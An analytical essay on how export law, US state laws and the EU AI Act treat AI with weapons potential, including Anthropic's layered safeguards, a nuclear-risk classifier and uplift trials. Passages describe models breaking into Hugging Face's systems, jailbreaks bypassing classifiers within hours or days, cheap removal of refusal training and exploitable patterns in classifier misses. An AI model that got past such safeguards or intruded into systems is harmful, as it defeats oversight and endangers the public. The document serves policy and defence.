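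The definition covers a system only if its harmful effect is available immediately or after a modification that takes few resources. The crop-monitoring model therefore falls outside it, even though the model might one day become useful to an army. This limit sensibly protects ordinary research. It also avoids a weakness of export law's "specially designed" test, which depends heavily on what the developer intended.

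However, the amount of work needed to adapt a model can change while the model stays the same. Teaching a crop-monitoring model to recognise destroyers is difficult without labelled pictures of destroyers, but it may take only an afternoon if someone publishes a good dataset. A regulator would have to reconsider old models whenever useful data or better training methods appeared.

The drug-discovery software from the 2022 experiment is another hard case. Its developers needed only a small change to make it search for toxic molecules, and Gupta and Reddie cite the experiment as evidence of danger. Their definition might therefore treat a small company's medical software as weaponised. That depends largely on whether a list of predicted poisons already counts as a capability to cause harm, or whether making one of them is a further step that needs substantial resources.

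The capability test would also cover a strong general-purpose assistant. Gupta and Reddie say their definition can exclude a large model that people use for harmless purposes if there are no credible ways to misuse it. But there will nearly always be a credible way to misuse an assistant with millions of anonymous users. The definition does not specify whether regulators should test the underlying model without its safeguards, which might classify every leading assistant as weaponised, or the finished product, which might exclude the public Fable but include the restricted Mythos. The 2023 order settled this by counting a model's abilities regardless of its safeguards.

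This would do little harm if the label only led to more testing, but much more harm if it required an export licence or a ban on public access, because people also use the same assistant to write letters and treat patients.

"Asymmetric advantage" is probably also too broad. Gupta and Reddie intend it to cover only systems that could plausibly change the outcome of a war, but their examples include logistics and intelligence analysis. Armies often win because they have better supplies, so a good program for scheduling trucks could qualify. It is also unclear whether the same program would count if the stronger side used it, since that side's advantage is not asymmetric in the ordinary sense. Regulators would have a clearer task if they replaced this criterion with a list of specific military functions, such as recognising targets or guiding a munition.

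### Testing what systems can do

Gupta and Reddie propose applying their definition through benchmarks, or standard tests, for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and military functions. Each benchmark would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. They criticise an existing benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because it mainly tests knowledge. Someone can answer questions about a nerve agent's ingredients without being able to make it.

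In a chemical test, evaluators would ask a system to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one. They would score the answer on predicted toxicity, novelty and feasibility of synthesis. For cyberattacks, they would measure how quickly a system produces working attacks on deliberately flawed software in an isolated environment. For target recognition, they might use overhead images and check how well the system performs when its sensors are degraded.

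The programme would test hardware, data and algorithms as well as finished models. Chip makers would have to lend new hardware to evaluators before getting export licences, and companies with large private datasets would provide samples. Researchers would then use these to build the best algorithms they could and find out which combinations were dangerous. A secure government computing facility would host the work, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI, would design the benchmarks. If evaluators found that a dangerous application ran on ordinary chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds.

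This would give regulators much better evidence than a count of calculations, especially about small models. But the chemical test, like the 2022 experiment, relies on another model to predict toxicity, and its predictions may be wrong. Evaluators cannot check them by making poisons and testing them on people. The programme would also pay researchers to build systems that would be dangerous if stolen, so its own security would be very important. The people behind the Ukrainian models and the Chinese dataset would have no reason to submit their work to an American office.

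No agreed set of capability tests exists yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law. Khan points out that even CBRN capability lacks agreed evaluation methods, and that the proposal would have CAISI develop them later with the companies it tests. A law that relied entirely on capability tests would be difficult to enforce until such methods existed.

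### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are meant as an easy-to-apply first filter, not as a measure of danger. They determine which developers must examine their models for dangerous abilities. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must set its own capability thresholds, assess its models against them and describe the safeguards it uses.

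California's law requires state officials to recommend each year whether to change its definitions. They must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. These are good criteria for choosing a filter. Compute does well on all three, while intent and capability each do badly on at least one.

Like defenders of compute thresholds, Gupta and Reddie accept that compute matters, and they would keep thresholds if regulators set them using evidence from benchmarks. The remaining dispute is largely about order. Defenders would use compute to select which models to test, while Gupta and Reddie would test models first and use the results to set the thresholds.

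The filter argument is persuasive for general-purpose assistants, whose abilities tend to grow with scale, but it weakens as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. For example, they can train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the laws do not clearly count the larger model's training towards the total. A threshold that covered the most capable models in 2023 may therefore miss equally capable ones later, even as it covers more models overall.

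A compute threshold is also safe only if another rule covers the dangerous systems that fall below it. Export controls already cover many small weapons tools, so the threshold does not have to. They cover biology models much less thoroughly, because the developers usually have peaceful aims and often publish the weights. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' foundation models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. Such legislation would still leave out a narrow protein model unless it also dropped the requirement that a covered model be general-purpose. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological data was an attempt to fill this gap, and neither state law has a similar provision.

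## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is almost the reverse of an arms export list. It excludes AI systems that serve only military purposes and regulates general-purpose models. Like the American laws, it has a compute threshold, but officials can also impose its strictest duties on a general-purpose model below the threshold. The Act probably doesn't count small but dangerous biology models as general-purpose, in which case this power doesn't cover them.

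### The military exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exclusion applies whether the user is a defence ministry or a private contractor. It also covers a system not offered in the EU if its output is used there only for military purposes. A European navy could therefore order a hull design from Luminary's submarine model in California without bringing the model under the Act.

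The word "exclusively" limits the Act's military exemption. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that covers systems with both military and civil uses. If a company sells a system for both, it must comply with the Act, although the Act does not restrict how an army uses the system. If an army adopts a system sold only for civil purposes, the army's use falls outside the Act. If a police force or an aid agency starts using a military system, it must make sure that the system complies.

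The Act would therefore cover PhysicsX's aerodynamics model if the company sold it to both airliner and missile makers. But the Act might require very little of PhysicsX, because its detailed duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, and to safety components of regulated products. Software that predicts the airflow over a wing is unlikely to fall into either category. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 also postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses and August 2028 for safety components.

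The preamble gives two reasons for the exclusion. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and international law already governs military activity, which makes it the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason is a good one for autonomous weapons, which states can review under Article 36, but weaker for design tools, which those reviews leave out. Still, the AI Act is mainly about health, safety and fundamental rights, and it is hard to see what it would add to the supervision of a submarine-design model.

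Critics have mostly worried about surveillance. In comments on a draft, ECNL (2022), a European civil-society group, objected that the phrase "military or defence" seemed to imply that the two differ. Statewatch's *Cop out* criticises the Act's security exemptions mainly because of what police and border authorities might do with them. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the Act's exclusion of national security contradicts earlier rulings by the EU's top court, which could narrow the exclusion in a future case. It adds that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act covers.

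These objections matter less for most weapons tools, since a police force has no use for a missile-design model. They matter more for some tools, such as a model that predicts how a nerve agent would spread through a city. An army could use the model to plan an attack or protect its troops, and a fire service could use it to plan an evacuation. A company that sold it to both would have to comply with the Act.

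### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots, from the models inside them, such as the language model that generates a chatbot's answers. Developers of general-purpose models have their own duties, whatever their customers build with those models.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It does not define "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this threshold because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many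 calculations.

The test is only a starting point. A model that turns speech into text may pass it, but isn't general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them can expect a dispute with the Commission.

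All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation. These duties have little to do with weapons. The duties more relevant to weapons apply only to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

### Systemic risk

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes:

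6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 calculations

That is above the European threshold but well below the American one. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the European threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training starts.

The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, such as test results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because under the guidelines a model with strong safeguards still has systemic risk, and the safeguards count only as a way of managing that risk. This seems right for weapons, because safeguards can fail, and a thief who stole the model's weights could try to remove them.

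The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, its training data, its types of input and output, and its number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would let officials only raise it.

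Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Publishing a model's weights does not remove these duties, although it exempts less advanced models from some of the paperwork. The Act is stricter than export law in this respect, since most export rules exempt published information.

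The Act is less strict with people who modify a published model. Under the guidelines, someone who retrains another company's model takes on the developer's duties only if the retraining significantly changes the model's capabilities or risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that would be 8 × 10^24 calculations. Removing a model's refusal training can take a tiny fraction of that compute, yet it may be the change that matters most for weapons risk. The guidelines would allow the Commission to treat such a case differently, but it would first have to find out who made the change.

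### The Code of Practice on CBRN weapons

The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention particular weapons, but a recital lists CBRN risks among the systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Its safety chapter requires developers to examine four risks for every model with systemic risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

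The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covers models that make it much easier for someone to obtain or use such weapons, and models that would make an attack much worse. It therefore applies to help for experts as well as novices. Developers have to define in advance what level of risk they would accept, test whether the model exceeds it, and add safeguards if necessary. If the risk remains unacceptable, they must not release the model. They also send the Commission a report on each model.

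Unlike California's law, the Code sets no minimum number of potential deaths for an attack to count as a risk. But developers set many of the acceptable risk levels themselves, so two companies could reach different decisions about similar models.

The Code also covers responsibility within companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. A company that did not assign these roles for weapons risks would not comply, even if its tests were good.

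Signing the Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A company that does not sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It could dispute how to test for CBRN risks, but it would struggle to justify not testing for them.

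### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

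The Commission seems to have started cautiously. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, reports that in late August the Commission asked several developers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. All three questions bear on weapons risks, but asking them is a much milder step than ordering a company to withdraw a model.

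### The protein model ESM3

ESM3 can propose new proteins, predict their shapes and suggest what they do. Its versions range from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the open version of the smallest model, while the larger ones are available only through an online service with safety filters. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* concludes that the AI Act probably does not cover ESM3 at present, but should.

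The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. The researchers estimate that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, production and weaponisation. They based these estimates on the model's documentation and did not test whether anyone could actually do better with it.

Making several steps a little easier can matter more than it seems. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each of seven independent steps. The chance of completing all seven is:

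0.5^7 ≈ 0.8 percent

If a tool raises the chance at four of the steps to 60 percent, the total becomes:

0.6^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 1.6 percent

The risk has doubled, although no single step changed much. But the total risk stays tiny if one of the other steps is nearly impossible because the attacker cannot get a laboratory or materials. The paper acknowledges that its model combines many of these practical obstacles into a single step.

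Its legal argument starts from the words "significant generality". The Act does not say whether a model must be general across many subjects or only within one. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks, handles three kinds of information about proteins, and can be built into many other programs. A recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 is above that size. Another part of the Act includes biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission can consider when it designates a model. The drafters would have had little reason to include them if biology models could never qualify.

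The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. They require language because, in the Commission's view, models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". ESM3 works with proteins and does not converse with its users. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically for chess, weather patterns or physical systems if they can perform only a narrow set of tasks, however much compute was used to train them. According to the paper, ESM3 closely fits this description.

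The computing figures are a further difficulty. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 calculations for the smallest version, which would put it above the guidelines' 10^23 threshold. But it also gives 771 billion training tokens, and the usual formula then produces a much lower figure:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 calculations

For the largest version, the same formula gives about 4.5 × 10^23, which would match the published figure if the developers ran the data through the model between two and three times. The paper probably lists the largest model's figure for the smallest one. If so, the version that anyone can download fails the guidelines' test on both compute and language. The large version fails only on language, but its developer can still refuse a user.

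The Commission's position fits the wording of the rules better than the paper's does. If five tasks with proteins make a model general-purpose, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind, temperature, waves and fog might qualify too. But the paper's position better serves the purpose of the rules, because a model could help with a biological weapon without being able to hold a conversation. The Commission could include ESM3 under the guidelines' existing exception for unusually versatile models, but it would have to explain why ESM3's versatility counts when a physical simulation's does not.

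The Commission's power to designate models does not solve this problem because it covers only general-purpose models. The paper suggests several remedies. The Commission could interpret the definition more broadly and designate ESM3, or revise the guidelines to count models that are general within one field as general-purpose. Legislators could amend the Act to cover dangerous models that are not general-purpose. The EU could also add biology models to its dual-use export list, but that would not address misuse within the EU.

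New guidelines would be the quickest solution, but a court could reject them, and a test of generality within one field might cover many harmless scientific models. An amendment aimed at dangerous capabilities would be more precise, but it would also have to address another exclusion, for models developed and used solely for scientific research. That exclusion might keep many university biology models outside the Act even if legislators changed the definition of "general-purpose".

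### A model that the developer never sells

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model "on the market", which seems to exclude models that only the developer's staff use. Such models can still be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. After the incident, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argued that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

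The guidelines partly support this view. They treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot might qualify, but one that researchers use only for experiments probably would not.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four possible ways to bring in-house models and systems under the Act and examines the objections. The most complicated objections concern research. The Act excludes models that serve only scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a model goes on the market. An AI company could describe much of its internal work as research or testing, but "testing" is not a very convincing description if a model spends a year writing software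 and running the company's computers.

The answer is clearer if the company eventually releases the model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run, and expects developers to assess systemic risks from then on. A developer that plans a European release therefore cannot leave all its CBRN testing until just before the release. A developer with no plans to release the model can more easily argue that these duties do not apply, even though the model may be more capable than its public ones and have fewer protections.

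The Act may also apply to general-purpose models that defence companies train and use only in-house. If a European missile maker trained such a model and used it only to design missiles, the model might count as placed on the market under the guidelines, because it is essential to a product the company sells. The military exclusion would cover the system its engineers use, but it refers only to AI "systems", while the research exclusions refer to both systems and models. A strict reader could conclude that the company still has a developer's duties for the model. A government could reasonably reply that the Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. The question may remain theoretical for some time, because few missile makers could afford to train such a model.

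### The four kinds of system

The Act's weapons-related duties apply mainly to large general-purpose assistants. Safeguards do not change an assistant's legal status, but strong ones make it easier for its developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A restricted-access version has the same status. The guidelines treat a developer's later changes to a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so lifting some protections for approved users does not create a new model or end the developer's existing duties. Offering the version to a few European customers still counts as placing it on the market. Restricting access can help a developer comply. Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General-Purpose AI Models* describes staged access and user vetting as the kind of safeguards the guidance recommends, and gives Anthropic's handling of Mythos as an example.

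Most civil specialist models, such as ESM3, are outside the general-purpose rules. But an assistant's developer has to assess what its own model can do with other tools, including specialist models that the assistant operates for users. The Act could therefore require tests of a chatbot that runs ESM3 without requiring anything of ESM3's developer.

The Act excludes purpose-built weapons tools that serve only military purposes, even if a contractor makes one by training a public language model on secret missile data. The retraining would almost certainly take less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's rough test the contractor would not take on the developer's duties. The original developer would still have to manage the risks of the public model, but the contractor's main legal concern would be export control.

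## Protections in general-purpose assistants and the nuclear-weapons classifier

Under the European Union's AI Act, good protections help an assistant's developer comply with the rules, but they do not exempt the assistant. Lawmakers could exempt any assistant with strong enough protections, which would give developers a good reason to invest in them and get useful systems to the public sooner. But the exemption would depend on protections that change from month to month and sometimes fail.

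The exemption would also have odd results for the four kinds of system. A public assistant might qualify while its restricted-access version might not, because the developer has lifted some of the protections. Most protein models have no safeguards, so a university laboratory could face duties that a large AI company would avoid. A tool built for weapons development, such as a missile-design model, could not qualify by refusing weapons work, because it would then be useless.

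### How the layers work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the protections on Claude Fable 5, the June 2026 predecessor of Fable 5.2. The first is a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. The policy cannot stop anyone from breaking it, but it gives the company grounds to close an account.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's extra safeguards, on harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. It gave a harmless response to 97.1 percent of them, and it refused 0.03 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These figures cover many kinds of harm, so they do not measure how well the model refuses weapons requests specifically. Still, a failure rate of about 3 percent would be worrying if refusal training were the only protection against someone who wanted a nerve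 agent.

Classifiers add a check from outside the model. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, and the user sees which model answered. In tests of hacking ability, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This supports the case for an exemption, because a user who cannot get past the classifiers gains little from the stronger model's hacking skills.

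Account checks let a developer relax these blocks for people it trusts. For example, Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers and has a verification programme for life scientists. Monitoring happens after the fact, using more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for signs of misuse, including attempts to get around the other protections. By then the user already has the answer, but a weapon may take months to build, which leaves the developer time to close the account or alert the authorities.

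The last layer is security for the model weights. The other layers depend on it, because the classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on the company's servers and a stolen copy of the model would lack them.

### The safety margin

A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

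The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A weak jailbreak may get the model to answer only requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic puts the jailbreak that led to the June 2026 export controls in this category. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

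Biologists faced greater restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier on rewritten rules, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Most everyday questions about health and schoolwork should now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so professional researchers cannot use Fable 5 for drug development.

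Some of these blocks are hard to avoid because medicine and weapons work can look alike. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Other scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom.

The August update also shows a practical problem with an exemption. Which requests the model blocked changed a lot in two months, although its name stayed the same. A regulator who had exempted Fable 5 in June would have had to examine it again in August. An exemption might also encourage the developer to block too many harmless requests, since missing a dangerous one would end the exemption, while blocking harmless ones would mostly affect users.

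### The nuclear-weapons classifier

Dangerous questions about nuclear weapons are especially hard for AI companies to recognise, because much of the knowledge needed is secret. For biology, a company can hire specialists and read published research. If a company wrote its own list of nuclear warning signs, it would have no good way to find out what it had missed.

Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads. In April 2024, NNSA experts began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret environment, where Anthropic believed no leading model had been used before. After a year of tests, Anthropic and the NNSA began building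 a classifier together. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result on 21 August 2025.

The NNSA and Anthropic each had information they could not share. The NNSA had to protect classified knowledge, so it drew up a list of risk indicators that it could legally show to Anthropic. The indicators distinguish signs of weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.

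Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so it tested the classifier on artificial questions rather than on their conversations. It generated these questions based on examples from the NNSA, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of questions at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results, and the company made improvements and repeated the process.

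In this test the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2 percent of the questions correctly. Since its only errors were missed weapons questions, these figures also reveal roughly what share of the test set was about weapons:

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

A set of 300 questions would therefore have contained about 220 weapons questions and only 80 harmless ones. Eighty is too few to rule out a modest false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless questions would still have about a 9 percent chance of getting all 80 right:

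0.97^80 ≈ 0.09

False alarms matter more in real use, where nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless. Suppose 100 in every million are attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the attempts but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as only discussions of current events. The classifier seems more useful for choosing which conversations to examine than for deciding by itself who is dangerous.

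The classifier also caught suspicious questions from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than results on a test set that Anthropic and the NNSA had used to refine the classifier. But a tester who asks deliberately suspicious questions is easier to catch than a foreign weapons engineer who tries to look harmless.

The 5.2 percent that the classifier missed matter more if they have something in common than if they are random, even though the overall detection rate is the same in both cases. If the misses were random, someone who needed dozens of answers would almost certainly trigger a flag, but a person who discovered a pattern in them could exploit it repeatedly.

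The project could be a model for rules on subjects that involve state secrets. The government would supply the warning signs and check the results, and the company would build and run the classifier. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could use it, but participation is voluntary. Independent researchers cannot easily judge whether the warning signs are the right ones, because publishing them would help people avoid detection. If the NNSA both chose the warning signs and certified the classifier, it would partly be evaluating its own work.

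### How much an assistant helps

Protections inconvenience honest users, so the case for requiring them depends on how much an unprotected assistant would help someone build a weapon. Most public trials that measure this help concern biology.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two small early trials, a 2024 trial with 15 groups and another with 30 experts. Neither found a significant effect. A later trial measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4.

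AI models did much better on written tests. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting. Those experts were answering questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. It was still unclear whether beginners could use such advice in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question with the largest public laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble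 making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease, and gave no instructions beyond the goals and safety training.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group.

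Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

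The benefit was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did better by themselves, so the novices were not making full use of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. This finding is weak support for an exemption, at least with the safeguards of 2025.

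*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, compares the two results and suggests that AI may help much more with analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger effect on planning than Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus.

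Newer models seem to help experts too. In one of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5, six two-person teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using AI. Three of the biologists were experts on plant disease, but two of the three teams without such an expert outperformed all the teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. There were only six teams, no team worked without AI for comparison, and nobody tested the plans on real plants.

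Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not generally replace the few leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, but could probably speed up a well-resourced team. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The model still made basic arithmetic errors and was too optimistic about its plans. In a separate exercise on biological attacks, none of the five teams produced a plan without critical gaps.

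Most of these trials compare AI with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) instead compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, but the comparison makes sense for a developer that wants to know how much risk its release would add.

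Added risk could be a poor basis for a rule, however, because each public release raises the baseline for the next one. A regulator that looked only at added risk could approve a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, and end up approving one it would have rejected at the start.

### How long protections hold

Government testers have shown that skilled people can get past even strong protections quite quickly. AISI tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before the model's release and, within a few hours, found a bypass that produced answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI warned that these results were interim and that part of the time went into adapting its methods, so the figures don't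 show how Fable 5 ranks against other models.

The American government's testing office, CAISI, also examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The two assessments are compatible, because experts can break protections within days even when those protections are much better than the ones on other models. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top specialists.

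Less expert attackers had more trouble. By 5 June 2026, participants in a public competition had made about 100,000 attempts to bypass similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two bypasses, each for a single fairly simple task, and no "universal" bypass that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the participants could not use highly automated attacks, and a determined group might. Anthropic's own automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

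These tests are only indirect evidence about protections against chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Someone who bypasses a cybersecurity safeguard may be able to attack a computer within minutes. Building a physical weapon takes much longer, so monitoring has a better chance of catching the person in time. But a bypass that produced one complete and correct procedure could do lasting harm even if the company blocked the bypass the same day.

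Passing a single test before release therefore does not justify a permanent exemption. Regulators could instead require repeated tests and quick repairs. CNAS (2026) argues that bypasses will persist, and recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet AI companies every month to compare the progress of attackers and defenders. It also wants the government to collect reports of new bypasses in one place, grade them by severity and respond accordingly.

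Outsiders who find a bypass need somewhere to report it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most AI companies exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes. It praises Anthropic's open reporting channel for Fable 5 but notes that the channel covers only cybersecurity, and it calls for a similar one for CBRN weapons.

### Grading a bypass

After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores the severity of cybersecurity bypasses on four criteria. Anthropic is working on the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

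| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One specific weakness | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the bypass into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
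| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker find the technique? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A bypass that gives an attacker nothing new gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

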